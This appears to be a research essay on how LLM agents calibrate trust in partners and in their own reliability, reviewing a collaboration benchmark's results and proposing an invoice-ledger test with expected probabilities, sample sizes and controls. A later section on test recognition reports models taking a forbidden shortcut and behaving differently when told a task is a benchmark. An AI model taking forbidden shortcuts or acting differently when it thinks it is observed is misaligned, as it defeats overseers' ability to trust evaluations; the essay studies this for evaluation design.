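An agent can update its beliefs correctly and still make a poor decision. Chu and Huang (2026) tested decisions directly in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, using 324 scenarios that cover 23 kinds of collaboration. In each scenario, a model makes three decisions about an imperfect partner, such as whether to rely on it, check it or help it. The rules give the partner's chances of success and all the costs, so Chu and Huang could work backward from the last decision to find the best action at every point. An action's regret is its expected total cost minus that of the best action, assuming ideal choices afterward.

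In one scenario, a partner can do three jobs, of types X, Y and X. For each type, the partner has a 70% chance of being strong, which means it succeeds 90% of the time. Otherwise it is weak and succeeds 30% of the time. The model can delegate each job for free or pay for a guaranteed backup. After the first job, there is a 40% chance that a software change resets the partner's strength at X, making it strong or weak with equal probability.

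If the first job succeeds, the chance that the partner is strong at X rises to 0.875, then falls to 0.725 because of the possible change. Delegating the last job then has an expected loss of 3.18, less than the backup's fee of 3.5. If the first job fails, delegating the last job would have an expected loss of 5.88, so the model should pay for the backup. The result of the Y job should make no difference. Using the backup on the first job has a regret of 0.91, including 0.23 for the information that delegating would have provided.

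Chu and Huang also wrote 36 pairs of histories with the same earlier actions but different evidence or rules. The best next action differs between the two histories in 31 pairs and is the same in the other five.

| Model | Best action chosen, all scenarios | Changed or kept its choice correctly (of 36 pairs) | Both choices best (of 36 pairs) | Bought a needless test (of 32 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
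| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 36 | 35 | 26 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 33 | 29 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 36 | 34 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 36 | 31 | 29 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 32 | 29 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 35 | 30 | 21 |

Claude Sonnet 5 always changed its choice when it should have, but in five pairs at least one of its choices was not the best one. In one pair, the best choice was to keep the basic contract after a partner's success and to pay more for a performance contract after a failure. Gemini and Sonnet reacted in the right direction but bought too much protection both times. They chose the performance contract after the success and an even more protective one after the failure.

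The models bought 108 needless tests, and 61 of those would have been useless even if they were free, because no result could have improved a later decision. How often a model checks is also a poor guide to how well it learns. In seven scenarios, the best first step was to divide the work so that its results revealed more about the partner, but Sonnet never did this. In seven matching scenarios where a paid audit provided the same kind of information, Sonnet always bought it.

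Giving models the exact probabilities of the partner's hidden states helped less than one might expect. In decisions with matching histories, Haiku corrected six errors but made five new ones. So part of the difficulty is choosing an action, even when the beliefs are right.

The benchmark is a weaker test of stability than of change. A model that handled only 55% of stable cases correctly would still have a 5% chance of getting all five right. Three decisions are also too few to reveal slow changes over a long episode.

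### If the partner were the agent itself

The benchmark's rules give the partner's success rate, but a tester would have to measure the agent's own reliability on similar tasks. That reliability can also change with the agent's record, since past errors in the context can make a model less accurate. An agent can learn whether its partner succeeded by delegating a job, but it can't learn whether its own answer is right just by doing the job, so a test of self-trust needs outside verdicts.

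Models may also treat their own record differently from another model's identical record. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's tendency to stick with an answer it could see disappeared when they attributed the answer to another model. A tester could show the agent the same twenty results twice, once as its own and once as another copy's. The results are equally good evidence about the agent in both cases, so any difference in its confidence would be a bias.

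### A proposed test

No one has run the following test. An agent totals invoices and has access to a ledger. Its instructions give its own reliability as 0.90, with the weight of ten observed cases, and the ledger's as 0.95, with the weight of 20. After the agent has built up a record, it writes a total for a new invoice, and the ledger then returns a different total. The agent states the probability that its own total is right, then enters one of the two totals or pays for a phone call to the supplier.

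| Record before the conflict | Correct shift in log-odds | Chance the agent's total is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32% |
| 20 answers without verdicts | 0 | 32% |
| 20 confirmed successes | +1.17 | 60% |
| 18 confirmed successes, 2 confirmed failures | 0 | 32% |
| 20 confirmed failures | −3.04 | 2% |
| 20 self-graded successes | about 0 | about 32% |
| 20 confirmed successes for the ledger only | −0.72 | 19% |
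| 20 confirmed successes for both | +0.45 | 43% |

The mixed record matches the starting estimate of 90%, so the agent's estimate should not change. The last two rows vary the ledger's record separately to test whether the agent compares the two records.

The conflict comes on the twenty-first invoice in half the episodes and on the sixty-first in the other half, after forty more invoices without verdicts. The correct shift is the same in both cases, so any difference in the agent's shift shows that the effect of the record fades or grows with distance.

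In a separate set of episodes, either the ledger starts to swap digits or the scans start to lose them after the thirtieth invoice, and the agent isn't told when this happens. The instructions give the chance of each change per invoice. Once evidence of the change appears, the agent should trust the ledger less if the ledger is at fault, and trust its own totals less if the scans are at fault. Some episodes should have no change, because otherwise an agent that always becomes suspicious would seem good at detecting changes.

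### What to measure

The adoption rate is the share of conflicts in which the agent enters the ledger's total. It is easy to count but can miss a change in the agent's confidence, since an agent that moves from 32% to 46% confidence in its own total should still enter the ledger's. The tester can learn more by varying the ledger's stated reliability. If the agent has no other evidence about an invoice, it should enter the ledger's total half the time when the ledger is exactly as reliable as the agent. The stated reliability at which this happens should rise from 0.90 without a record to 0.967 after twenty confirmed successes.

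The tester calculates the shift in log-odds from the agent's stated probabilities. A stated probability of 100% has infinite log-odds, so the tester has to cap extreme values, for example at 99.5%.

The checking rate is how often the agent looks up an invoice when it doesn't have to, and it should be compared with the rate for the same agent without a record. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) shows why this comparison matters. In a survival game, agents could pay a coin to check a teammate's part of a password, and submitting a wrong password was fatal. With a teammate that was always right, Claude Opus 4.6 made 1.3 checks per game and GPT-5.4-mini made 1.2, so they looked about equally trusting. But without memory of earlier games, Opus made 4.9 checks and GPT-5.4-mini only 1.9, so the teammate's record had reduced Opus's checking much more.

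Chen also found that the timing of failures affected checking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at a teammate that had failed in two consecutive games, but only 24% at one whose two failures came further apart. The agents had to infer these failures, and two in a row may be easier to notice. Still, the proposed test should place the two failures in the mixed record together in some episodes and apart in others.

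Regret measures how well the agent acts on what it believes. In the earlier example, a phone call that settles the conflict was worth up to €58 before the streak and up to €71 after it. If the call costs €60, the agent should make it only after the streak. An agent that enters its own total without calling after the streak has a regret of €11, even though it updated in the right direction.

### How many conflicts the test needs

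Suppose the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference between adoption rates of 50% and 60%, at the usual 5% significance level. Each arm (each group of episodes under one condition) then needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25 / 0.10² = 392 conflict cases,

where 0.25 is the largest variance a yes-or-no outcome can have. Detecting a difference between 50% and 55% takes about four times as many. Conflicts within one episode can affect each other, so each episode should have only one. Eight records and two positions then require 6,272 episodes, plus those with a silent change.

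The tester can use fewer conflict invoices by giving the same ones to every arm and comparing the agent's choices on each invoice. If the choices in two arms differ on 30% of invoices, about 233 are enough.

### Other explanations and how to rule them out

An agent's confidence or accuracy may change because its context is long, and the size of this effect probably depends on the type of task. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ran ten open models through 23,392 episodes. Between the shortest and longest tasks, partial-credit scores fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Longer tasks can also be harder for reasons other than length, so these figures can't be used as a general correction for it. The proposed test instead controls for length with an arm that keeps the same twenty answers but replaces each verdict with a neutral message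 of equal length.

That arm also shows whether the agent keeps its own total just because it can see twenty earlier totals. The test could borrow another control from Kumaran and colleagues. In some trials, they hid the adviser's answer and asked the model to answer again, which measured how often it changed its answer without new information.

Difficulty is harder to control, because real failures usually come from harder invoices. The conflict invoices can be the same in every arm, but the earlier ones will differ. One solution is a task with an adjustable standard. Suppose the agent estimates shipping weights, and each firm accepts estimates within a tolerance that the agent doesn't know. The same twenty estimates could all pass at one firm and all fail at another. The verdicts would be true, and the rest of the text would be identical. A tester who used ordinary logs instead would also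 have to deal with streak selection bias.

Invented histories can mislead, as when agents copied a check that researchers had written into an earlier task. An OpenAI paper, *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, describes having a new model continue real conversations with identifying details removed, but another model wrote the earlier turns. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had models judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Their judgments depended partly on which model had written the transcript, and regenerating up to nine of the last messages did not remove this effect. It is therefore safer to have the tested agent produce its whole record.

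The agent may also recognize the test. The twelve models in *EvalDetectBench* distinguished tests from real use with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.89. But recognizing a test doesn't necessarily change behavior. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that telling agents they were in an evaluation had no significant effect on their success rate. Telling them the correct objective or a wrong one shifted that rate substantially, in opposite directions. An agent that sees a perfect record and then a conflict might guess that the test is about overconfidence and defer to the ledger for that reason.

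Newer models may be more sensitive to the mention of a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports a quick experiment, which peralice calls very tentative, on the effect of adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while Fable 5.1 did so in 53%, down from 57%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of a test shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, but objects that Anthropic says little about how the model's behavior changed.

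If the agent suspects a test equally in every arm, much of that suspicion's effect cancels out when the tester compares arms. But twenty perfect results may look more artificial than a mixed record. The tester should ask a separate copy of the model which transcripts look like tests, and compare its answers across arms. Some episodes should also state a different objective, such as speed. If the effect of the record stays the same in those episodes, recognition of the test is unlikely to explain it.

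### How to read the results

The table shows how different values of β would appear after twenty confirmed successes, with α at zero.

| Updating | β | Agent's estimate of its reliability | Chance it gives its own total in the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.900 | 32% |
| Deficient | 0.5 | 0.942 | 46% |
| Correct | 1 | 0.967 | 60% |
| Excessive | 2 | 0.989 | 83% |

The tester should fit β separately for successes and failures, because an agent that overreacts to successes and underreacts to failures can still have a normal average β. That agent's confidence would tend to climb over a long episode even if its true reliability stayed the same.

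The arms in which confidence should not change reveal other errors. If confidence rises after twenty answers without verdicts, the cause is the length of the context or the presence of the agent's own answers in it. If confidence rises further when the agent has approved those answers itself, the agent is bootstrapping. If adding a perfect record to the ledger makes no difference to the rise, the agent is ignoring the ledger's successes.

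An agent can also pass the log-odds test but fail the regret test. Its probability estimates are sound but it uses them badly, so the surrounding software could make the final choice from those estimates instead. If β is near 1 on the twenty-first invoice but well below 1 on the sixty-first, the record has less influence on the agent's estimates later in the episode. Repeating the counts just before each decision might restore that influence.
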